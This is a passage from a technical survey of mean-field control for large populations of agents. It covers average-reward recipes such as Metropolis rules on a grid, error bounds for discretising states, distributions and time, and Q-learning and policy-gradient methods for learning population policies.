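For finite N, Bayraktar and Kara offer an alternative condition called minorisation. With probability at least q, an agent's next state must be drawn from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent's state, its action and μ. They require this only for some values of the common noise, but this paragraph assumes it for all of them. The planner can then use relative value iteration, which subtracts the value at a fixed μ after every pass to stop the estimates from growing. Each pass multiplies the error by at most 1 − q^N, where the error is the spread between the largest and smallest differences from the solution. With q = 0.9, this factor is 0.65 for ten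 agents but 0.99997 for a hundred, in which case it takes about 26,000 passes to guarantee that the error halves.

Minorisation is uninformative for an infinite population unless q = 1. Standard ergodicity conditions require the possible next states from any two starting points to overlap. Without common noise, an infinite population moves deterministically, so two different distributions usually lead to different next distributions and the condition fails. Bayraktar and Kara therefore rely on continuity in the limit.

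They also show that a finite team may need personalised policies, using an infinite-horizon version of the earlier example with two agents, who incur a cost of 1/2 whenever they are together. If both apply the same randomised rule to the list of their states, their average cost is at least 1/4. If each agent's rule instead uses its own state and μ, they can toss fair coins while they are together and stay put once they are apart. The expected total cost is then 1, so the average cost is 0.

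### Solving a static problem first

The average criterion simplifies the problem most when the reward depends only on μ, the agents move independently of one another, and there is no common noise. Bäuerle's recipe has two steps:

1. Find the distribution μ* that maximises r̃(μ), ignoring the dynamics.
2. Find action probabilities Q̄*(a | x) under which the population converges to μ* from any start.

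No single-step reward can exceed r̃(μ*). Under Q̄*, the reward converges to r̃(μ*), so its average does too, and Q̄* is therefore optimal.

In statistics, Markov chain Monte Carlo methods solve the same problem as the second step, making a random walk visit states with prescribed frequencies. For agents on a graph, Bäuerle uses a version of the Metropolis algorithm. An agent at x considers moving to each neighbour x′ with probability κ. It always makes the move if μ*(x′) ≥ μ*(x), and otherwise makes it with probability μ*(x′)/μ*(x). Under μ*, as many agents then move from x to x′ as from x′ to x, so μ* is stationary.

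Engineers had already steered robot swarms in this way. *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem* (2020) cites earlier work that used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to reach a desired density. Bäuerle's result shows that this method solves a control problem when the desired density comes from the static problem.

The choice of κ affects whether the population converges, as well as how fast. On a ring of four nodes with equal targets and κ = 1/2, agents move at every step, so a population that starts at one node alternates forever between the two pairs of opposite nodes. Any smaller κ prevents this alternation.

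### Avoiding congestion on a grid

Bäuerle's example is a 3 × 3 grid whose agents should stay as far apart as possible. The nodes are numbered row by row from 1 to 9, and an agent can stay or move to an adjacent node. Nodes that are one, two, three or four edges apart have distances 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2. The reward is the average distance between two agents drawn at random from the population:

r̃(μ) = Σ Δ(x, x′) μ(x) μ(x′), summed over all pairs of nodes

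where Δ(x, x′) is the distance between x and x′. The best distribution is

μ* = (7, 2, 7, 2, 1, 2, 7, 2, 7)/37

with 76% of the population at the corners. To check this, compute the average distance from each node to the rest of the population. From a corner it is

(4 × 1 + 15 × 1.4 + 4 × 1.7 + 7 × 2.2)/37 = 47.2/37 ≈ 1.276

and the other nodes give exactly the same number. Shifting a few agents from one node to another therefore has no first-order effect on the reward. Because this reward is strictly concave over distributions, μ* is the unique maximum. A uniform spread earns 1.225, and putting a quarter of the population at each corner earns 1.25.

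Suppose first that agents always reach the node they aim at, and take κ = 1/4. An agent at node 2, in the middle of the top side, has target share 2/37. Its neighbours are corners 1 and 3, with shares of 7/37, and the centre, with 1/37. It moves to each corner with probability 1/4 and to the centre with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and stays with probability 3/8. The complete rule is:

| Position | To each adjacent corner | To each adjacent side node | To the centre | Stay |
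|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | – | 1/14 | – | 12/14 |
| Middle of a side | 1/4 | – | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Centre | – | 1/4 | – | 0 |

The flow from corner 1 to node 2 is 7/37 × 1/14 = 1/74, and the flow back is 2/37 × 1/4 = 1/74.

Each agent needs only its own position and this table, so it does not have to observe μ or communicate. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) notes the same advantage when a fixed transition matrix is used to steer large swarms. When the transition probabilities change over time, the methods it describes require agents to exchange information and estimate the current distribution.

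Selfish agents would also accept μ*, because every node is equally far from the others on average. With other rewards, such as those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, they would reject the planner's optimum.

### How much the grid policy loses

If everyone starts at corner 1, the reward approaches 1.276 as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

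The total shortfall over all steps is 7.7, and it is smaller for other starting distributions. The relative values therefore stay bounded as β tends to 1, so A4 holds. With β = 0.99, the optimal value is at most 127.6, so the policy loses at most 6% of it. With β = 0.999, the policy loses at most 0.6%.

N agents move independently, and each is at distance 0 from itself, so their expected reward at every step is 1 − 1/N times that of the infinite population. No arrangement of N agents earns more than 1.276. A hundred agents therefore lose at most 1% in the long run, and at most 7% in total when β = 0.99 and they all start at corner 1.

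Slower rules with the same stationary distribution have the same average reward as this one. For example, reducing κ from 0.25 to 0.0025 would only make convergence about a hundred times slower. A planner who discounts should therefore also compare convergence speeds.

General rates for average rewards exist in a related model, where agents interact only through shared budgets, such as a limit on how many machines a company can repair at once. For several budgets with costs that depend on the state, earlier work had an optimality gap of order 1/√N. In *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a linear program for the best stationary frequencies of states and actions, which plays the role of the static problem. They reduce the gap to order 1/N when the program's solution is non-degenerate and locally stable and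 a single agent following it settles into one long-run pattern.

The population still fluctuates around its target by about 1/√N. But near the target, the policy makes the reward and the expected next distribution linear in μ, apart from rounding to whole numbers of agents, so positive and negative fluctuations largely cancel. The rounding leaves an error of order 1/N. With two actions and a single budget, other policies achieve gaps that fall exponentially in N under similar conditions.

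### When the recipe fails

**Agents cannot hold the best distribution.** Suppose an agent on the grid reaches the node it aims at with probability α, and otherwise ends up at one of its other options with equal probability. At least a share 1 − α of the agents at corners then leave at each step. Agents on the sides can replace them with probability at most α + (1 − α)/3. Since the corners should hold 28/37 of the population and the sides 8/37, balance requires

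28(1 − α) ≤ 8(1 + 2α)/3

or α ≥ 0.76. Above this threshold a suitable rule exists, though not always the Metropolis rule with κ = 1/4. Below it, the planner can maximise the reward over the distributions that some rule can keep stationary. For α = 0.5, the best of these has 53% of the agents at corners and earns 1.250, only 2% less than μ*. The population cannot do better by cycling between distributions, because the reward is concave and the transitions do not depend on μ.

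**The best distribution leaves some states empty.** In Bäuerle's second example, people on a rectangular market square want to be far from each other but close to an ice cream vendor. With squared distances, the best distribution puts everyone at the four corners. If people can cross only part of the square in one step, a fixed rule that keeps this distribution stationary must never let anyone leave a corner, so a crowd that starts at one corner stays there. The planner can instead target a nearby distribution that places a few people between the corners, which is ε-optimal, or let the rule depend on time or on the current distribution μ. *Mean-Field Controllability and Decentralized Stabilization of Markov Chains, Part II* (2017) characterises the distributions, including some with empty states, at which rules that respond to local densities can stabilise a swarm on a graph in continuous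 time.

The example of the two file formats has several best distributions, since it is equally good for everyone to use the first format or for everyone to use the second. If half the population aims for each, the reward is zero. Bäuerle notes that agents must then communicate to choose a solution. A shared rule fixed in advance is enough, but some agreement is necessary. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) makes the same point about infinite populations in general.

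**Common noise keeps moving the population.** The distribution therefore never settles at μ*. Suppose that at each step, with probability 0.1, a shock sends everyone on the grid back to corner 1. The Metropolis rule then earns 0.78 on average instead of 1.276, and it is no longer optimal because the speed of recovery now affects the average. One step after a shock it earns 0.26, whereas dividing the population equally among corner 1 and its two neighbours would earn 0.76. With such shocks, the average reward is exactly 0.1 times the discounted value from corner 1 with β = 0.9, so the planner must again solve a discounted problem. Bäuerle finds a simple solution for common noise that varies the probability α. If agents can aim at any node from any other, the planner can choose the same best aim at every step.

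**Transitions depend too strongly on μ.** A rule designed for the population at μ* may drive it away when it is elsewhere. Bäuerle guarantees convergence if

γ = γ_W + γ_Q γ_A + γ_S < 1

where γ_W, γ_A and γ_S bound how much an agent's next state responds to the distribution, its action and its own state, and γ_Q bounds how much its action probabilities vary with its state. The distance W(μₖ, μ*) after each step is then at most γ times what it was before. In the two-state example with the doubling imbalance, the even split is stationary, but the population moves away from it after any disturbance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the next state is 0.5x + 0.4a + 0.3 times the population average, plus noise, and agents choose a = −0.5x, then γ = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1 and the theorem does not apply. But the action reduces the effect of x to 0.3, so the distance still shrinks by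 a factor of 0.6.

A similar balance lets a planner in continuous time replace the population with a single agent's history. On the grid, an agent following the Metropolis rule spends 7/37 of its time at each corner in the long run, which equals the corner's share of the population. Kouhkouh (2026), in *From Distributional to Temporal Interactions in McKean–Vlasov Games and Control*, extends this to diffusing agents whose movements depend on the population. The single agent responds to the record of where it has been instead of the current distribution. If the costs are regular enough and the force that brings two paths together is stronger than the population's influence, the single-agent and population versions have the same long-run cost under every admissible feedback rule. They therefore have the same optimal rules, and a planner can estimate a rule's average cost from one long simulated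 path.

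## Discretising states, actions and distributions

A computer can store a value for each of finitely many distributions, but a hundred robots that may stand anywhere in a corridor have infinitely many possible distributions. Bayraktar and colleagues turn such a problem into a finite one in stages and bound the loss at every stage. They prove that the loss tends to zero as the grids become finer, but their bounds are far too loose to help a planner choose a grid.

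In their model the planner minimises costs, and states and actions lie in compact subsets of Euclidean space. The transitions and costs satisfy the Lipschitz conditions of the previous section, with constants K_f and K_c. The average-cost results in that section required 2K_f < 1, but the discounted case requires only 2βK_f < 1.

### The estimate behind the bounds

Suppose two populations start a distance W apart, and matched agents take the same actions and receive the same noise. As in the previous section, the distance between the populations then grows by a factor of at most 2K_f per step, and their average costs differ by at most 2K_c times the current distance. Since either population can imitate the other, their optimal discounted costs differ by at most

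2K_cW (1 + 2βK_f + (2βK_f)² + …) = 2K_cW / (1 − 2βK_f)

### Making the actions finite

Suppose the planner keeps a finite set of actions such that every original action is within L_A of one in the set. Rounding each agent's action to the nearest one changes the average current cost by at most K_cL_A. It also moves the next distribution by at most K_fL_A, which by the estimate above adds at most 2βK_fK_cL_A/(1 − 2βK_f) to later costs. These two amounts add up to K_cL_A/(1 − 2βK_f). The planner rounds at every step, so the total loss is at most

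K_cL_A / ((1 − β)(1 − 2βK_f))

With β = 0.9, K_f = 0.4 and K_c = 1, the bound is about 36L_A. If the planner rounds speeds between −1 and 1 to the nearest of 21 evenly spaced values, then L_A = 0.05 and the loss is at most 1.8.

### Dividing the states into bins

With finitely many actions, the rest of the procedure for N agents is:

1. Divide the state space into M bins, none wider than L.
2. Form a finite problem whose state is the number of agents in each bin. Its costs and transition probabilities are averages over all the populations with those numbers, using weights that the planner chooses.
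3. Solve the finite problem, for example by value iteration.
4. At each step, count the real agents in each bin, look up the solution, and assign actions to the agents in each bin in the proportions it prescribes.

The bounds do not depend on the weights in step 2, as long as every combination of bins has positive weight. If nᵢ agents are in bin i and there are k actions, the number of ways to assign actions is the product of C(nᵢ + k − 1, k − 1) over the bins. Twenty agents with two actions have 3,125 options when they are spread evenly over five bins, but only 21 when they are all in one bin. (The paper's formula for this number does not depend on how the agents are spread, so it cannot be right in general.)

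To see where the error comes from, consider two populations with the same number of agents in every bin. We can pair their agents bin by bin, so the populations are at most L apart. If both take the same action and behave optimally afterwards, the estimate above implies that their total costs differ by at most

D = 2K_cL / (1 − 2βK_f)

The finite problem replaces each population's cost by an average over its cell, the set of populations with the same bin counts. This introduces an error of at most D at each step, so the optimal cost of the finite problem is within D/(1 − β) of the true optimal cost.

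The loss from using the finite problem's policy can be larger. At each step the chosen action may cost up to D + βD/(1 − β) more than the finite problem predicts, because both the current average and the predicted future are slightly wrong. The prediction itself may exceed the true optimum by D/(1 − β). Together these give at most 2D/(1 − β) per step, and summing over all steps gives

4K_cL / ((1 − β)²(1 − 2βK_f))

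| Approximation | Quantity bounded | Bound for β = 0.9, K_f = 0.4, K_c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite actions | Loss in total cost | 36 L_A |
| State bins | Error in the optimal cost | 71 L |
| State bins | Loss from the resulting policy | 1,430 L |

If the states fill the interval [0, 1] and costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a total cost above 10. The bound of 1,430L is below 10 only with at least 143 bins. A hundred agents can be distributed among 143 bins in about 10⁷⁰ ways. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires more than 14,000 bins on the interval, or about 400 million in a unit square.

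The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose that at every step each robot in a corridor from 0 to 1 delivers a parcel to a depot at either end, at a cost equal to the distance. A robot at x then moves to 0.4x + 0.6z, where z is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Here K_f = 0.4 and K_c = 1, and each robot should choose the nearer depot. With five equal bins, the finite problem picks the right depot in the four outer bins, so only robots between 0.4 and 0.6 can be sent to the wrong one. The total loss is at most 0.35, compared with a bound of 286. After the first step the loss is proportional to L², because a narrower middle bin contains fewer robots and each wrong choice adds less distance.

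### What happens when 2βK_f is 1 or more

If 2βK_f ≥ 1, the series in the estimate diverges. Bayraktar and colleagues illustrate this with agents who have no decisions to make. An agent at x incurs a cost of x and moves to x plus the population's average position, so K_f = 1. If everyone starts at 0, they stay there and the total cost is 0, but if everyone starts at 1, their position doubles at every step and the total cost 1 + 2β + (2β)² + … is infinite for β ≥ 1/2.

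The example shows that the distance between two populations can grow by a factor of 2K_f at every step, so no smaller factor holds for all models with a given K_f. It does not show that binning fails under the paper's assumptions. The positions leave every compact set, whereas on a compact state space the costs are bounded and the values of any two populations differ by a finite amount. The agents also have no actions, so a coarse grid cannot lead them to a wrong decision.

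We can make the example compact by stopping agents at 1, so that x′ is the smaller of 1 and x plus the average. With β = 0.9, a population at 0 still has a value of 0, but one that starts at 0.001 reaches position 1 after ten steps and has a value of 3.9. A population that starts at one millionth has a value of 1.4. The value is continuous at 0, but bins would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide to keep the value from varying by more than 0.1 within the lowest bin.

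On a compact space, violating the condition therefore slows convergence but doesn't prevent it. When 2βK_f > 1, the optimal cost changes by at most a multiple of W^γ between populations a small distance W apart, where γ = |ln β|/ln(2K_f) is the exponent Motte and Pham use for the error from a finite population. Repeating the argument for bins with this estimate gives a loss of order L^γ. In the compact example, γ is 0.15, so halving the bound requires bins about 96 times narrower.

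The policy may lose much less than this. If the agents could steer back towards 0, a planner would notice them leaving the lowest bin and could correct them before the cost became large.

The condition also excludes harmless models in which agents can stay where they are, unless β < 1/2. If we use the separate constants from the convergence rates, K₁ for the agent's own state and K₂ for the population, the condition becomes β(K₁ + K₂) < 1. This holds for every β < 1 when agents do not influence each other and never move further apart under the same actions and noise.

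### Why the infinite population needs a second grid

Binning the states is enough to make the N-agent problem finite, but a million agents can divide among five bins in about 4 × 10²² ways, and a controller still has to assign different actions to agents in the same bin. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore let N go to infinity after binning, so that all agents can sample their actions from the same rule. The same bound on the error in the optimal cost from binning still applies, because it does not depend on N.

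In this limit the problem is no longer finite. Binning restricts where the agents can be, but the share of agents in each bin can be any number between 0 and 1. With five bins, the possible distributions form a continuous four-dimensional set.

Motte and Pham point out that with finite state and action sets this is at least a standard continuous problem. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the agents' transitions, they bound the change in the next distribution by

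(1 + K)(2‖μ − ν‖ + largest change in the action probabilities at any state)

where ‖μ − ν‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. General-purpose methods for Markov decision processes therefore apply, with error bounds in terms of the original constants. However, the factor in front of ‖μ − ν‖ is at least 2, so a geometric series like the one above diverges for β ≥ 1/2.

One could round the distribution of the N agents directly, without taking the limit, but the planner would then have to remember how it rounded. Bayraktar and colleagues give an example with four agents, three in state 1 and one in state 0. Suppose the planner rounds this to a distribution with everyone in state 1, and the solution for that distribution assigns half the agents to each of two actions. To carry it out, the planner has to record which agent it moved from state 0 to state 1 when rounding.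 With a shared random rule, each agent looks up the action probabilities for its own state.

### Two ways to discretise the distributions

Both of Bayraktar and colleagues' methods use a grid of distributions whose shares are multiples of 1/n, which are the distributions that n imaginary agents could have. With M bins, the grid has C(n + M − 1, M − 1) distributions. For five bins, that is 10,626 distributions when n = 20 and about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ when n = 1,000. The choice of n sets the grid's resolution and is unrelated to the size of the real population.

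**Nearest-neighbour grid.** The planner solves the limit problem on the grid, rounding each next distribution to the nearest grid point. To apply the policy, the planner observes the real distribution, rounds it in the same way, and announces the result. Each agent then samples an action from the rule for its own bin and the announced distribution. The loss is at most

C (L + mₙ)

where mₙ is the greatest distance from any distribution to the grid.

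**Sampling the population.** The planner instead observes n agents picked at random and treats their distribution as that of the whole population. The finite problem imitates this by replacing each next distribution with that of n independent draws from it. The loss is at most

C (L + Mₙ)

where Mₙ is the expected distance between a distribution and that of n draws from it, in the worst case.

The constants C depend on the model but not on n, and both theorems assume 2βK_f < 1. Here Bayraktar and colleagues treat any two different bins as one unit apart. The Wasserstein distance is then the share of the population that would have to change bins, although the paper's formula gives twice this share. For five bins the numbers are:

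| n | Grid points | Greatest rounding error | Average sampling error, population spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,626 | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 4.6 million | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.12% | 2.5% |

The rounding error shrinks like 1/n and the sampling error like 1/√n. The grid also takes less computation to solve than the sampling model. Action probabilities are continuous too, so suppose there are two actions and the planner rounds their probabilities to multiples of 0.1. Each distribution then has 11⁵ = 161,051 possible rules, which for n = 20 makes about 1.7 billion pairs of a distribution and a rule. On the nearest-neighbour grid without common noise, each pair leads to exactly one next distribution. In the sampling model, each pair can lead to any of up to 10,626, so one pass of value iteration may need about 2 × 10¹³ terms.

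The advantage of sampling is that the planner has to observe only n agents at each step, even in a population of a million. The planner can keep this advantage without solving the more computationally demanding model, by solving the nearest-neighbour problem and applying its policy to the distribution of n sampled agents, which is always a grid point. The argument used for the two bounds also gives a loss of order L + Mₙ for this combination, because mₙ ≤ Mₙ.

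The proofs of both theorems use a Lipschitz constant for the optimal cost of the binned problem, but this constant may not exist. If the agents have no noise of their own, a tiny change in μ can move everyone in one bin into another. The agents' actual positions barely change, however, so the jump in cost is of order L, and the bounds still hold with a different C.

Narrower bins reduce L but increase the number of bins M, which increases both the rounding error and the size of the grid. Rounding can misplace up to about M/(4n) of the population, so the planner has to increase n as well. With ten bins and n = 100, the grid already has 4.3 × 10¹² points.

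A move to the next bin adds as much to this rounding error as a move across the whole space, because agents in neighbouring bins may have completely different instructions. Motte and Pham avoid this problem by using stand-in states to carry a rule to a nearby distribution. Each agent follows the rule for a stand-in bin, chosen so that the population takes exactly the actions planned for the grid point. Only the physical distance between an agent and its stand-in then matters. On an interval of length 1 with equal bins, this distance need not exceed 1/(2n) on average, however many bins there are.

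### Discretising time

Many populations move continuously, and their planner has to choose a time step before using any of these methods. Pradhan and Yüksel (2025), in *Near Optimality of Discrete-Time Approximations*, study agents whose states follow a diffusion:

dXₜ = b(Xₜ, μₜ, aₜ) dt + σ(Xₜ, μₜ) dBₜ

The drift b is the agent's average velocity, which depends on its action. B is a Brownian motion, which supplies independent random shocks at every instant, and σ is their strength. Pradhan and Yüksel assume that:

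- b, σ and the costs are bounded, continuous, and Lipschitz in the state and the distribution;
- the set of actions is compact;
- the actions do not affect σ, and there is no common noise.

The planner holds each action fixed for a time h and replaces the diffusion with the Euler-Maruyama scheme

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + b(Xₖ, μₖ, aₖ) h + σ(Xₖ, μₖ) (Bₖ₊₁ − Bₖ)

where the increment of B is normally distributed with variance h in each direction. With discount rate ρ, the discount factor per step is β = e^(−ρh).

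For any policy that changes actions only at the grid times, the scheme approximates the expected cost over a finite horizon with an error of order √h. The noise moves an agent by about √h within one step, so using its position from the start of the step introduces an error of about that size. The Lipschitz conditions limit how much this error affects later movements and costs. The constant in this error bound does not depend on the policy or the number of agents, but it grows faster than exponentially with the horizon.

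The optimal cost of the discrete-time problem converges to that of the diffusion as h tends to zero, but Pradhan and Yüksel do not prove a rate of convergence. They show that the discrete-time optimum is at most order √h below the diffusion's. In the other direction, they know only that policies with piecewise constant actions come arbitrarily close to the diffusion's optimum, not how short the pieces must be.

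Reisinger, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Time Discretization in Extended Mean Field Control*, obtain convergence rates when dynamics and costs depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. Their first result assumes that the drift is linear, the noise is again uncontrolled, and the costs are convex with Lipschitz derivatives. The optimal action then changes by only about √h during a time h, so holding it constant over that time adds little to the cost. The optimal cost converges at rate h^(1/2) and the optimal control at rate h^(1/4). Pradhan and Yüksel do not need convexity, but their boundedness condition excludes linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so neither set of assumptions contains the other.

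Reisinger and colleagues also prove that the error in the optimal cost is of order h if the value functions are smooth enough. They cite earlier results for controlled diffusions without mean-field interaction, with rates of h^(1/6) and h^(1/4) for bounded Lipschitz coefficients and of order h for coefficients with four bounded derivatives. Their experiments, on models of agents that try to align their velocities, are consistent with an error of order h.

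A simple linear-quadratic example has the same rate. Agents on a line choose their speed a, receive independent noise with σ = 1, and incur a cost of (x − m)² + a² per unit of time, where x is an agent's position and m is the population's average position. If agents can adjust their speed continuously, the best speed is m − x and the long-run average cost is 1. If the planner instead solves the Euler-Maruyama version and holds each speed for a time h, the average cost in the original system is 1.050 for h = 0.1 and 1.005 for h = 0.01.

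### Combining the approximations

Pradhan and Yüksel discretise time first, then replace the infinite population with N agents, and finally discretise the distributions. The first step works because its error for a fixed policy does not depend on N. For a fixed time step h, they can use the discrete-time theory of Sanjari and colleagues, which guarantees that a policy from the infinite-population limit is nearly optimal for large N. Working in discrete time also avoids a convexity condition from earlier work on policies of this kind.

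Pradhan and Yüksel state the result as if a single N were large enough for all small time steps h, but their proof shows only that each small h has a large enough N, which may depend on h. The last step also requires noise in every direction, so that the population has a positive density everywhere. This step gives no rate, so the combined theorem guarantees an ε-optimal policy but doesn't specify which h, N or grid to use.

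The explicit bounds of Bayraktar and colleagues do not fill this gap directly. An agent barely moves over a short time step, so K_f is at least about 1. Since β is also close to 1, the condition 2βK_f < 1 fails. Using separate constants K₁ and K₂ helps if σ is constant and the agents stay in a bounded region, because K₁ + K₂ is then about 1 + gh for some growth rate g, and the condition becomes ρ > g. But the bound on the policy's loss is proportional to L/h², so halving the time step h requires bins a quarter as wide to keep the same bound.

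The exponent may be pessimistic, but bins that are too wide for the time step cause real errors. Suppose robots in a corridor of length 1 move at speeds up to 1, without noise, and the planner uses ten bins and a time step of h = 0.01. In the limit problem, Bayraktar and colleagues represent each bin by a single point, for example its centre. A robot that starts at the centre of a bin moves at most 0.01 in one step, so in the finite model no robot ever leaves its bin. To avoid this, the planner needs bins narrower than 0.02 or a time step longer than 0.05. Averaging over each bin, as in the procedure for N agents, gives the right average speed, because a tenth of the robots in a bin cross its edge at each step, but it spreads the robots out more than in reality.

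## Learning a policy from data

Every method so far needs formulas for the transition function T and the reward r. A planner who has only a simulator, or a real population to experiment on, has to learn a policy from samples. The learning methods resemble those for a single agent, but the planner needs data on many different distributions μ and has to account for the policy's effect on μ. Sampling also adds to the errors from the finite population and from discretisation.

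### Why agents cannot learn from their own states alone

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, keeps a table with an entry q(x, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent moves q(x, a) towards the reward it received plus β times the largest entry for its next state, which doesn't require knowing T or r.

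If every agent in a large population kept such a table and trained it on its own reward, all the agents would learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. In that game, a cooperator receives 4c − 1 and a defector receives 4c when a share c of the population cooperates.

Training on the average reward 3c removes the selfish incentive but gives each agent very little information about the effect of its own action. With N agents, one agent's switch to cooperation raises the average by 3/N. If the others choose at random, their choices give the average a standard deviation of about 1.5/√N. For a hundred agents, the effect is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The number of rounds an agent needs to detect the effect grows in proportion to N, and in an infinite population there is no effect. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative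 Agents in Mean-Field Control*, call this the credit-assignment problem. An agent may credit a useless action with a high reward that came from the rest of the population doing well at the same step.

The entries also have no fixed values to converge to, because the reward for an action depends on μ, which keeps changing as the other agents learn.

### Q-learning on the distribution-level problem

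Carmona, Laurière and Tan, in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Gu, Guo, Wei and Xu, in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-Learning for Cooperative MARL* (2021), apply Q-learning to the population as a whole. The state is μ, and the action is a rule Q̄(a | x) that gives the agents in each state their action probabilities. Let q(μ, Q̄) be the value of using the rule Q̄ now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

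q(μ, Q̄) = r̃(μ, Q̄) + β E[ max over Q̄′ of q(μ′, Q̄′) ]

Carmona and Laurière give a version for finite state and action sets:

1. Choose a grid of distributions and a grid of action probabilities, and set up a table with an entry of zero for every pair (μ, Q̄).
2. Apply the rule Q̄ to a population with distribution μ for one step. Observe the average reward r̃ and the next distribution, and round the latter to a grid point μ′.
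3. Replace q(μ, Q̄) with (1 − η) q(μ, Q̄) + η [ r̃ + β max q(μ′, ·) ].
4. Repeat with another pair.

The learning rate η is 1/(1 + n)^κ, where n is the number of earlier visits to the pair and κ lies between 1/2 and 1. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the entry for "cooperate with probability c" is 3c, so the planner finds the best rule after trying each one once.

The planner must sometimes try rules that look inferior, and the whole population must try the same one together. If each agent experiments independently, the experiments average out and an infinite population without common noise follows a single fixed path, so the planner never sees what happens at other distributions. Agents therefore need a shared coin to explore, even though those in the left-right example needed separate coins to act well. But trying a random rule now and then does not guarantee that every pair comes up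 often enough. A planner with a simulator that can start from any μ can avoid this problem by going through the table in order.

The size of the table is the main obstacle. In the computer network example, each computer has four states (defended or not, infected or not) and two actions. If the shares are multiples of 1/20 and the action probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 1,771 distributions and 11⁴ = 14,641 rules, or about 26 million entries. If all agents in the same state must act alike, there are only 2⁴ = 16 rules and 28,336 entries. But this restriction can greatly reduce the value, from 10 to 0 in the left-right example.

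### How much data the table needs

Carmona and Laurière prove that with enough updates, every entry is within a given error of the true value with high probability. They assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz and that every pair is updated at least once in any C consecutive updates. The required number of updates grows at least as fast as C^4.3, even with the best choice of κ. If the planner goes through the smaller table in order, C = 28,336 and C^4.3 is about 10¹⁹, not counting the other factors in the bound.

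This is far too pessimistic for some problems. Without common noise, μ′ is not random in an infinite population, so the planner has no need to average over samples and can set η = 1. The updates then converge at least as fast as value iteration. With β = 0.5, ten passes, or about 283,000 updates, reduce the error by a factor of a thousand. The planner needs a small η only when common noise or a finite population makes μ′ random.

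More data cannot remove the rounding error. If the average reward and the next distribution both have Lipschitz constant 1, and β = 0.5, the error bound for the smaller table is the learning error plus four times the largest rounding distance. On the grid of multiples of 1/20, this distance is 0.05, so the bound never falls below 0.2.

When two rules have nearly equal values, even a small error in the table can make the worse one look better. Carmona and Laurière therefore assume a minimum gap between the values of the best and next-best rules when they prove that the planner recovers the optimal rules. A planner who wants only an ε-optimal policy does not need this assumption. If every entry is within e of its true value, always choosing the rule with the highest entry loses at most 2e/(1 − β).

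The theorem also assumes that the planner observes the distribution of an infinite population. Gu and colleagues connect this setting to one with N agents. Their method interpolates between grid points with kernels, and they prove that neither its convergence rate nor the number of samples it needs depends on N. Using the result for N agents adds an error of order 1/√N.

Later work replaces the table with a smaller representation. Bayraktar and Kara approximate the value by a weighted sum of chosen functions. Their agents first explore to estimate a model of the rewards and transitions, and then compute a policy from it. Benjamin and Abate object that a separate exploration phase is impractical in many real systems. Carmona and Laurière also use a pair of neural networks, one for the policy and one for q, which can handle continuous states and actions. They test this method on problems such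 as the computer network, but note that convergence guarantees for such methods are still an open problem.

### Following the slope of the reward

A policy gradient method needs no table of values. It starts from a policy π whose action probabilities depend on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. It then estimates how the total reward changes with θ, and moves θ a little in the direction of improvement. The classical version, REINFORCE, averages

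(total reward) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ)

over sampled trajectories, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely.

In a large population the estimate omits the effect of θ on μ. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose the parameter is c itself and each agent's choice is its next state. REINFORCE compares cooperators with defectors at a fixed c and estimates the slope as (4c − 1) − 4c = −1. But raising c also increases every agent's reward at rate 4, so the true slope is 3, and REINFORCE moves c in the wrong direction.

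Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, estimate the missing part without formulas for r and T. They consider finitely many states, a horizon of T steps and no common noise. At each step, they add an independent normal random number times σ to every log μₜ(x), and rescale so that the shares add up to 1. (They write ε for σ.) They then simulate an agent whose policy, transitions and rewards respond to this perturbed distribution. If rewards tend to be higher when the perturbation exaggerates the share of cooperators, a policy that raises this share is worthwhile. Their estimate, which they call MF-REINFORCE, is the average of

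Σₜ ( Λₜ · ∇ log μₜ / σ + ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ) ) Gₜ

where Λₜ is the vector of random numbers at step t and Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards. The policy term is absent at the last step, when there is no action.

They obtain ∇ log μₜ with the same trick. The share of agents in state x at time t is the expected value of a reward of 1 for being in x at that time. The formula for this reward uses ∇ log μ only at earlier steps. The gradient is zero at step 0, because the policy has had no effect yet, so they can start there and work forwards.

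A smaller σ makes the estimate less biased but noisier. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1/2 and ∇ log μ known, the true slope is 3, and the expected estimate is 2.92 for σ = 0.2 and 0.92 for σ = 2. But with σ = 0.2, the estimate from one trajectory has a standard deviation of about 23, and the average over 200 trajectories still has a standard deviation of 1.6. Subtracting the average reward from Gₜ first would reduce the single-trajectory standard deviation to about 9.

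The method is model-free in that it uses no formulas, but it needs a simulator that accepts any distribution as input. A real population has only one distribution at a time, so a planner cannot expose a single real vehicle to the congestion that a different distribution would cause. The planner must also observe μₜ or estimate it from many simulated agents.

### What the policy gradient guarantees

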